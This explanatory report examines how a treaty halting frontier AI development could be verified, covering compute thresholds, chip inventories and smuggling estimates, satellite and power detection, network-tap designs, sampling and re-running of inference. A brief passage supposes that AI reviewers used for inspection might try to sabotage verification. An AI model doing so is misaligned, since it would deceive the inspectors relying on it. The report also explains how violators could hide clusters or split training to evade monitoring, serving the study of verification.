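# Verifying Limits on AI Development with Present Methods and with Narrow AI Tools

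## What verifying an AI moratorium means

An AI moratorium is an agreed halt to developing AI systems beyond a stated limit. Verifying it means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party is keeping the agreement. States have verified limits on missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons for decades, using inventories, inspectors and satellites. AI is harder to verify because a finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and researchers can carry the ideas behind it in their heads. Most proposals therefore start with chips, because developers need thousands of costly, specialised ones to train a leading model, and inspectors can count them.

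The usual case is two governments that distrust each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China would each check that the other was following a bilateral agreement. They define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The party that must show it complies is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In a bilateral deal, each state is both. Confidence is a matter of degree, so deciding how much is enough is partly a political judgement.

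Verification is distinct from monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means collecting observations, for example with a camera over a rack of chips. Verification means using those observations to check compliance, as when inspectors compare the footage with a register and conclude that forty chips are missing. Enforcement means responding to a breach, such as by imposing sanctions. An agreement can be strong at one of these and weak at another, since a state may detect a breach promptly but have no good response.

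### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Analysts measure the size of a computing job in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. AI chips are processors specialised for doing enormous numbers of these operations at once. Analysts commonly compare them with Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

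Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers usually pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then post-train it for particular uses. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A moratorium could stop new training while still letting people use existing models.

### The draft agreement and its thresholds

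The most detailed public text comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. The team intends the halt to last until developers can proceed safely, which it thinks could take decades. It calls its numbers best guesses that need further study.

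The draft limits training by total compute, which can be counted in advance. The preferred option was to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Compute used in the run | Rule in the draft | Time needed by 1,000 chips (worked example below) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight | Up to about 7 hours |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring | More than about 7 hours |
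| Above 10^23 FLOP, in post-training | Prohibited | More than about 3 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than about 29 days |

The post-training limit deals with models that exist before the agreement begins. Developers have already released the weights (the parameters) of many of these models, so governments cannot recall them, but they can still try to prevent large modifications. The technical body could also grant exceptions even above the top threshold, for example for medical systems or self-driving vehicles.

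These limits are below the training compute of frontier models at the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They set the threshold low to leave a margin for better training methods, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year and so make any fixed threshold less effective over time.

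To see what 10^24 FLOP means in practice, take 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of their peak. Their combined speed is then

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second,

and the time to reach the threshold is

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

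The run would take about three days on ten thousand chips and more than nine months on a hundred, but the total would be the same, roughly 694,000 chip-hours. A verifier can use this fixed total. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets the verifier check it, and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. They add that this last step is difficult for most methods of classifying chip activity.

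The draft's limit on undeclared hardware, 16 H100-equivalents, is based on the same arithmetic. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Under the worked example's slower assumptions, reaching 10^24 would take five years. Either way, a single small cluster seems unlikely to break the main prohibition. The post-training limit is easier to break, because 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days at the rate Scher and colleagues use.

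### Where the chips are, what they compute, and who is doing research

A party that says it is complying makes three claims, and each calls for a different sort of evidence.

The first claim to verify is where the chips are. Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into facilities declared to the technical body, and to give it a register of the chips' type, quantity, location and, where available, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

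Inspectors can confirm that registered chips exist, but it is harder to establish whether there are unregistered ones. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their proposed limit of 16 chips is far below the size they expect outside searches to detect, and enforcing it relies on sales records, domestic police work and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track than old ones because production is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them, although China has an emerging supply chain.

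The second claim is about how the chips are used. A rack of chips looks much the same whatever job it is running. The draft lists possible checks: resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and operator declarations that inspectors test by rerunning some of the declared work. If none of these gives enough assurance, the chips must stay switched off. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the operator would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

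*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), an engineering paper on recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, separates three questions within this claim. The first is which workloads to allow, which is a matter of regulation. The second is whether a declaration matches what the chips ran, and the third is whether the declared workload obeys the rules. The last two are separate technical problems, because an operator could truthfully declare a forbidden job or falsely describe a permitted one.

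Training and inference differ physically. With the methods of 2025, training on many chips requires them to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables between groups of chips can make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. Telling harmless inference from harmful inference is harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could partly set that problem aside because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That premise quickly became outdated. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A data centre that only runs finished models could then be used for AI research.

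The third claim is about research by people and by AI systems. A cap on compute alone would leave developers free to find methods that need less of it. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It also covers research that would undermine the checks, such as work on distributed training (training one model on chips in several places). States would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain free.

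Research leaves less physical trace than a data centre, and evidence about it comes mostly from people and documents. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations; Scher's later paper lists 28 candidate mechanisms. It also uses "verification" more broadly than usual, including measures that discourage violations without detecting them.

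### Who might break the agreement

How hard these claims are to check depends on who is cheating. Scher names three kinds of possible violator. The first is a covert state project, run by people who are very good at security, which might have secret data centres and might be unknown to the verifier. The second is an established AI company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has great technical skill but is known to the authorities and generally obeys the law. The third is a small group or rogue academic, possibly driven by ideology, with few resources and likely to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI.

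Companies are the easiest to verify, because inspectors know where to go and can demand access. Most of the draft's measures, including registers, advance reports and resident inspectors, suit them well. With a covert state project, the main task is to discover that it exists. Even perfect inspections of every declared site help only indirectly, by making it harder to divert chips and staff. For small groups, the difficulty is where to set the computing limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100-equivalents to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so a lower limit would bring more ordinary academics under inspection, while a higher one would leave more powerful clusters unmonitored. Scher and Thiergart design for well-resourced states throughout, so a method that fails their demanding standard may still be good enough for a company.

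### Existing technology and narrow AI tools

Existing technology here means equipment and methods that inspectors could use now or build from parts on sale. Counting chips and installing cameras clearly qualify. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. Limiting the data rate between groups of chips probably qualifies too, since Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor modifications to current equipment. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips do not yet qualify, because Scher and colleagues think they need two to five more years of development. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used, but they also found that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

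A narrow AI tool is an AI system built for, or confined to, one kind of task. In verification, the task might be classifying power measurements as training or inference, or reading code for signs of restricted research. Such tools partly overlap with existing technology. Programmers can already buy AI reviewers, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, that search code for bugs and security flaws, and Scher suggests that some of these could be adapted into narrow AI tools that look for violations.

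The word "narrow" adds to the ambiguity because it can describe either a model or the restrictions on its use. A small classifier trained only on power measurements can only classify power measurements. An AI code reviewer normally relies on a general-purpose language model that its operator has restricted to reviewing code, but the same model could also write that code. The difference would matter legally under a moratorium because the draft leaves room for new application-specific systems but would not let anyone build a more capable general model, even to improve inspections.

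A bug-finder that is on sale may also be unfit for inspection, because its customers want it to succeed, while a programmer under inspection may want it to fail. Scher lists conditions for relying on AI review: the AI reviewer must have the relevant skills, resist manipulation and not be trying to sabotage verification itself, and outside inspectors must be able to confirm that the right review takes place every time.

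### Policy in December 2026

No treaty limits AI development, and the proposals with the most prominent backers would not halt it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories were requesting preparation, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and did not ask for development to slow now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation with mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.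 The legislation would also let the government block dangerous training, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement would cover how armed forces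 use AI but would not limit training, chips or research.

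## What chip tracking and remote observation have found

When Scher and Thiergart surveyed the field in 2024, they knew of no attempt to track the world's AI chips centrally. The evidence on whether anyone could do so comes from two efforts with other purposes. Private researchers compile public records of chips and data centres, mostly to study the industry, and have traced most chips to an owner but far fewer to a building. American officials have tried since October 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China, but several hundred thousand have probably reached the country.

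### Building an inventory

An inventory of leading AI chips can start at the factory because fewer than 20 plants fabricate them, by Scher and Thiergart's count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies two more bottlenecks. TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Inspectors could compare the companies' records, since nobody can finish more chips than the memory supply allows.

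China's chip factories would need inspectors too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, expects a memory shortage to limit Chinese chip output for some years. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Production records give the total number of chips, and sales records show who bought them. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, calls for collecting several years of these records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Owners would declare where the chips are now, and inspectors would visit to count them or check a random sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also proposes comparing buildings with their design documents, as nuclear inspectors do, and consulting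 suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment. Each step checks the one before it. For example, chips are missing if sales records show that a company bought them but the company cannot show them to an inspector.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites in *Diversion and resale* (2026), while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These figures alone cannot show whether someone diverted the remaining processors, roughly 50,000, or whether they are somewhere Nvidia did not look.

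Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Some of the rest belong to smaller firms, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to a particular facility. Measured by computing capacity instead of number of chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the coverage of its data-centre database at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

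These counts are rough. In April 2026 the researchers found that they had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Governments could demand private records and would presumably count more accurately, but a moratorium needs a very accurate count. An inventory that covered 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents would miss 200,000. Networked together, these could reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in about an hour and a half, at the rate Scher and colleagues use.

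Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips. Monitoring would start on day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. The draft sets a 120-day deadline, but its appendix allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

Starting a register early would help a good deal. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, about half of all the capacity sold is less than nine months old, so a factory register started nine months before a moratorium would cover about half the world's stock when the moratorium began. The older half would still have to be found, and if the agreement also capped production, new chips would no longer shrink its share of the total.

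### The smuggling record

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. American officials cannot inspect Chinese data centres at will, so evidence of violations comes mainly from criminal cases, journalists and trade records. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that employees diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. Another case concerns $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips (Quartz, 2026).

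Epoch AI used this kind of evidence to estimate total chip smuggling from both the export and import sides. On the export side, public allegations from 2024 and 2025 added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted that figure for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

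The estimate from the Chinese side multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). With an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, it came to about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

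The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The analysts let the detection rate vary from 10% to 80%, guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the analysts' table of diversions, and prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court. Both estimates rely on some of the same cases, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

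An earlier estimate was even less certain. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers called the data patchy and likely unreliable. They estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

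Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating, and Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia had sales records and had catalogued equipment at Megaspeed's sites, but it still could not determine whether Megaspeed had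 smuggled chips.

### From export controls to a shared inventory

The leaks in export controls do not show that a treaty inventory would leak as badly, because the receiving country would take part in the inventory. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so dealers can advertise them. Under a moratorium, China would have to outlaw unregistered clusters and admit inspectors. The United States also depends on countries that did not write its export rules. In March 2025 it was asking Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

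Sales records go out of date, so any inventory would begin with hundreds of thousands of chips that are not where the seller's records put them. Scher and colleagues assume that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China, and they include black-market monitoring among their methods. The cooperation argument applies only to smugglers who act against their government's wishes, because police on both sides would be looking for them. If the government itself wanted to keep chips off the register, the other side would have to look for them without its help, and the export-control record would be a better guide to the chances of finding them.

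A chip's location also does not show who uses it. The smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, a practice US rules generally permitted in April 2026. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). To enforce it, officials need to know a data centre's customers as well as its address. A moratorium would bind customers of every nationality, so its inspectors would care more about what a chip computes than about who rents it.

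### Location checks by signal delay

Inspectors could check some locations without travelling. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, a server at a known place exchanges messages with a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 km of Singapore and cannot be in China. In optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, the limit is nearer 200 km. Networks add other delays, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away. Using several servers narrows the area, but the check is better suited to confirming a country or region than a building. Scher and Thiergart consider this imprecision an advantage, because an owner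 could show that a chip had not gone abroad without revealing exactly where it was.

The reply also has to come from the right chip, so each chip would sign its messages with a secret key. The check is only as trustworthy as the protection around that key. Some existing chips, including H100s, have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they are secure against the most capable states. Developers could seal an existing chip and a separate secure processor together in a tamper-proof enclosure instead of waiting for better-protected chips. The enclosure and processor might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit.

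Less secure chip tracking could arrive sooner. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that current chips lacked tracking firmware (built-in software) and would need an update, which owners could decline. They suggested bundling the update with security patches and rated the tracking as somewhat useful for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer, mainly against individuals and companies. In the United States, a bill called the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced chips. Congress was still considering additional export controls when Huang testified in December 2026, according to The Korea Times.

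### What satellites can see

Satellites need no permission from the country below, and they are good at finding large sites. Analysts at Epoch AI look for three things together: cooling equipment around a building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment also lets them estimate what is inside. From the number and size of the fans they work out how much heat the equipment can remove, and then calculate

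IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Dividing the result by the power that each chip needs, with its share of the servers and networking, gives the number of chips.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Most of the analysts' estimates are less precise, and they expect about 80% of their power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

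Analysts with no inspectors in China have remotely tracked the growth of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, when images showed some of its cooling fans turning. Two more buildings were running by August 2026. Using images and company disclosures, the analysts estimate the campus at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be between about 121 and 238 MW. A verifier could use this kind of evidence to confirm that a declared site exists and is growing, but not to tell whether 10,000 chips were missing from it.

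Smaller sites are harder to recognise. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it would fit into about 2,000 square metres. Its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A facility with a tenth of the computing power has cooling equipment like that of many ordinary buildings. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten say is visible, alongside the training times that Scher and colleagues calculate.

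| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an image shows | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large, distinctive site | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling unusual for the building's size | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling common on commercial buildings | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 117 days |

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than finding one in a large country. Epoch AI, which usually begins its searches with news reports, company announcements or existing databases, warns that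 it can miss sites below 100 MW.

### Power, customs and financial records

Electricity records also help verifiers monitor the same large sites. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a verifier who knew how much energy a data centre received could estimate how many operations its chips had performed. They caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

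A data centre uses a lot of electricity steadily through day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of commercial customers have similar demand.

Scher and Thiergart consider whether power data could reveal a cluster of 5,000 H100s. They think it would be too small to stand out, since it would draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same computing power draws less power each year and becomes harder to find this way.

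Customs data can reveal a large flow of chips but not where the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A surge in one country's trade is harder to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose 366% in the year to March 2025, to $1.87 billion. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the chips on.

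Records of individual shipments are more specific but reveal much less diversion. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutions. The shipments amount to less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures, and C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

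Financial records might fill in some of the detail. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware for officials to compare with customs data, and they cite a bank's report that helped uncover an international bribery scheme. Bank reports can therefore start an investigation, but it is unclear from that case how small a chip purchase they would catch. At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 5,000 would cost around $156 million, while one at the draft's limit would cost no more than many ordinary business purchases.

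### Distributed training and the case for counting chips

These limits matter more because a large training run doesn't need to be in one enormous building. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres might be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 chips were of concern, but developers have already begun to spread training across sites. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model on groups of 4,096 chips in several data centres, and researchers are finding ways to train with less communication between sites.

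Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. The run would draw about 120 MW in total, which would stand out at a single site, but each of the 20 data centres would draw only 6 MW. They suppose that the split might raise the cost by 30%, which a determined state could afford. Their estimate is a judgement about where the technology is heading, and in 2024 most large runs still used one or a few data centres. Algorithmic progress also reduces the number of chips a run needs. At the rate they cite, about threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. Limits on research might slow this trend during a moratorium but would probably not stop it at once.

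For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips first and use the search for buildings as a supplement. AI accounts for less than a fifth of the power that data centres use, so a rule covering every data centre would require inspecting many that have nothing to do with AI, including sensitive government sites. A chip register would also let inspectors add up chips across sites, however many buildings they occupy. The register is weakest for chips that left the factory before tracking began.

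Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as smaller clusters become a concern, while the monitoring of new chips and declared sites remains workable. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stock only once, at the start. A secret cluster could be no larger than the number of unexplained chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at roughly a million based on public information. That limit is far too high to reassure a rival government, and they do not think remote observation could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Better sales records would lower the limit, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might find some of the chips that were still unexplained.

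## Engineering studies and prototypes for checking what data centres compute

Once inspectors know where a group of chips is, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. Reading the code, data and outputs would show this directly, but no government would let a rival do so freely, because these contain trade secrets, customers' private messages and sometimes military work. Engineers have therefore been designing ways to answer an agreed question, such as whether a site has trained a model, while revealing as little else as possible.

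Several components of these verification systems work in laboratories, but the most detailed design for a whole system exists only on paper. The simplest sensor, a power meter, did badly when researchers measured how much it could miss.

### A design for parties that distrust each other's chips

Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes equipment that a data centre could add to its existing chips, in principle using parts already on sale. The draft assumes that neither state can trust a complicated chip that it did not make itself. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip just by changing how it treats the silicon, and that inspectors would struggle to find the change even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides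 could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

In Cankaya's design, each party therefore relies on its own computers and the parties compare results. The only parts they must inspect together are simple ones without any processor, such as a splitter that copies the light from one optical fibre into two. A single request to a chatbot would pass through the system like this:

1. The request enters a group of servers through a cable with a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The answer leaves through the same cable.
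2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the traffic. The hash is a cryptographic commitment, so it fixes the record without revealing it.
3. The hashes go to the verifier, and the prover gets an identical copy. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.
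4. The prover keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic was.
5. At some later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
6. The prover puts that traffic into a secured evaluation environment inside its own data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
7. The environment contains at least three small computer clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the computation and judges whether it obeyed the rules.
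8. If the clusters agree, the environment releases the finding to both sides. By default this is little more than a list of the hashes that passed.

If the prover cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have made a false declaration or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. If the clusters disagree, the environment releases nothing and the parties also investigate. Even a refusal to release a finding reveals a little information, so the parties would agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate.

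Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which are too complicated to trust. Cankaya proposes putting a simple trusted computer in charge of a fast untrusted one. The trusted computer passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so the fast machine can match it only by doing the calculation. Judging whether the work obeyed the rules is easy when the rule is a list of approved models, but other rules require judgement, which Cankaya would leave partly to AI systems.

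Network taps are already common outside AI. Deutsche Börse used 60 tapping and recording devices to monitor its exchange network in Frankfurt. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at a data centre's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. That estimate assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the volume of user requests and replies, but the real mix of traffic is still unknown. Taps inside the data centre would have to be phased in.

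The design suits inference better than training. For inference, a tapped boundary could enclose as few as several hundred chips, because little besides requests and replies has to cross it. Chips training a model together exchange far more data, so the boundary would have to surround the whole cluster, or the taps would have to work on the much faster internal cables. The hardware firm Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters can work at those speeds.

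Cankaya wants the system to take weeks or months to deploy and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system could meet these requirements. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to ensure that data left the servers only through tapped cables. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden signals below a few kilobits per second is more realistic than eliminating them. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from ordinary network traffic, but it runs on a reprogrammable switch. A treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made.

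### What random samples can rule out

Sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one record in every thousand is false, the chance that 3,000 checks include at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. This doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so a very large site needs no more checks than a small one. The table gives Cankaya's figures.

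| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | About 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | About 100% | 99.995% |

If 0.1% of the records at a site with 200,000 H100s were false, they could represent the work of 200 chips. At the rate used in the first worked example, those chips would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 145 days. A verifier checking 3,000 records a day would check 435,000 in that time and expect about 435 of them to be false. Cankaya thinks sparse checks can deter a state that wants to keep its violations secret, because such a state has to avoid detection every time.

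Sampling handles honest errors much less well. Suppose that one record in 100,000 fails to match because of a hardware fault. At 3,000 checks a day, inspectors would get a false alarm about once a month. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every mismatch as cheating, but a cheater could blame a malfunction if they ignored them all. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. The draft leaves open what those investigations would involve, which is partly a political question.

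### Re-running declared work

A model can give slightly different numbers when it is asked the same question twice. AI chips add many numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a calculator that keeps only three digits gives 100 for (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn, but gives 101 for 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). A verifier therefore has to accept small mismatches without being sure that rounding caused them.

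*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs matched in every bit when they used the same chip model, software, number format, division of the model among chips, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions came from a routine for compressed models in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

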